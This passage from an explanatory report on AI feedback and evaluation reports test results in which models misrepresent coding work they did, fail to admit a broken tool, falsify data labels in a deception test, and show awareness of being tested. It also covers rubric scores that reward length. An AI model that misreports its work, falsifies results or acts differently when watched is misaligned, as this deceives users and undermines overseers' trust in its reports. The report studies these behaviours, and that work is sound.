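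The test also contains only conversations in which a user noticed a mistake. A model could do better on the test and still make convincing errors that nobody reports, like the misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Independent fact-checks of a random sample of conversations would give a better estimate of how common those errors are.

OpenAI tests some forms of dishonesty without relying on users to notice them. One test gives the model a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the broken tool about ten times as often as Astra. In another test, Sol misrepresented the coding work it had done about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so that comparison is weak evidence of the rate in normal use.

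The system card also includes outside results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo does not regard the low rate as substantial evidence about how well aligned Astra is.

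Some evaluations now correct for qualities that make answers look better. HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers for clinicians, uses a rubric that longer answers have more chances to satisfy. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after the same adjustment. The correction removes some of the advantage of length, but the rubric score still combines medical accuracy with other qualities.

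### Information that would connect behaviour to feedback

Evidence from deployed systems covers real users at a scale that no experiment on raters can match, but it is hard to interpret because companies change several things at once, keep their reward weights private and usually measure the results themselves. Published tests of recent models can show that behaviour has improved, but not whether better ratings, clearer guidelines or some other change was responsible.

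To trace a behaviour to feedback, outsiders would need to know where each reward signal came from. If it came from human raters, the company could publish the question raters were asked, their guidelines, and whether they had time and sources to check facts. If it came from an AI judge, it could publish the judge's instructions and its accuracy on answers that people had checked carefully.

Disclosing the weights would help, but readers would also need the scale of each signal's scores, because multiplying the scores by ten and dividing the weight by ten leaves the total reward unchanged. It would be more useful if companies trained otherwise identical models with and without a given signal, tested both on prompts that contain false beliefs, and published the results. This would be expensive for the largest models. Companies could run the comparison on smaller ones, although the effect might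 differ with size.

A company could have independent experts check a random sample of answers that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down, then publish how often users approved of accurate and inaccurate ones. Grouping the results by whether the user had been right would show how much of the approval went to unwarranted agreement. Releasing only totals would protect users' privacy.

Researchers would also need to report the system prompt and any memory or profile that the model received. They could then repeat the test without that information, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, to separate the effects of context from those of training. For Gemini's images, Google could have resolved much of the uncertainty by publishing examples of users' requests alongside the prompts that reached the image generator.
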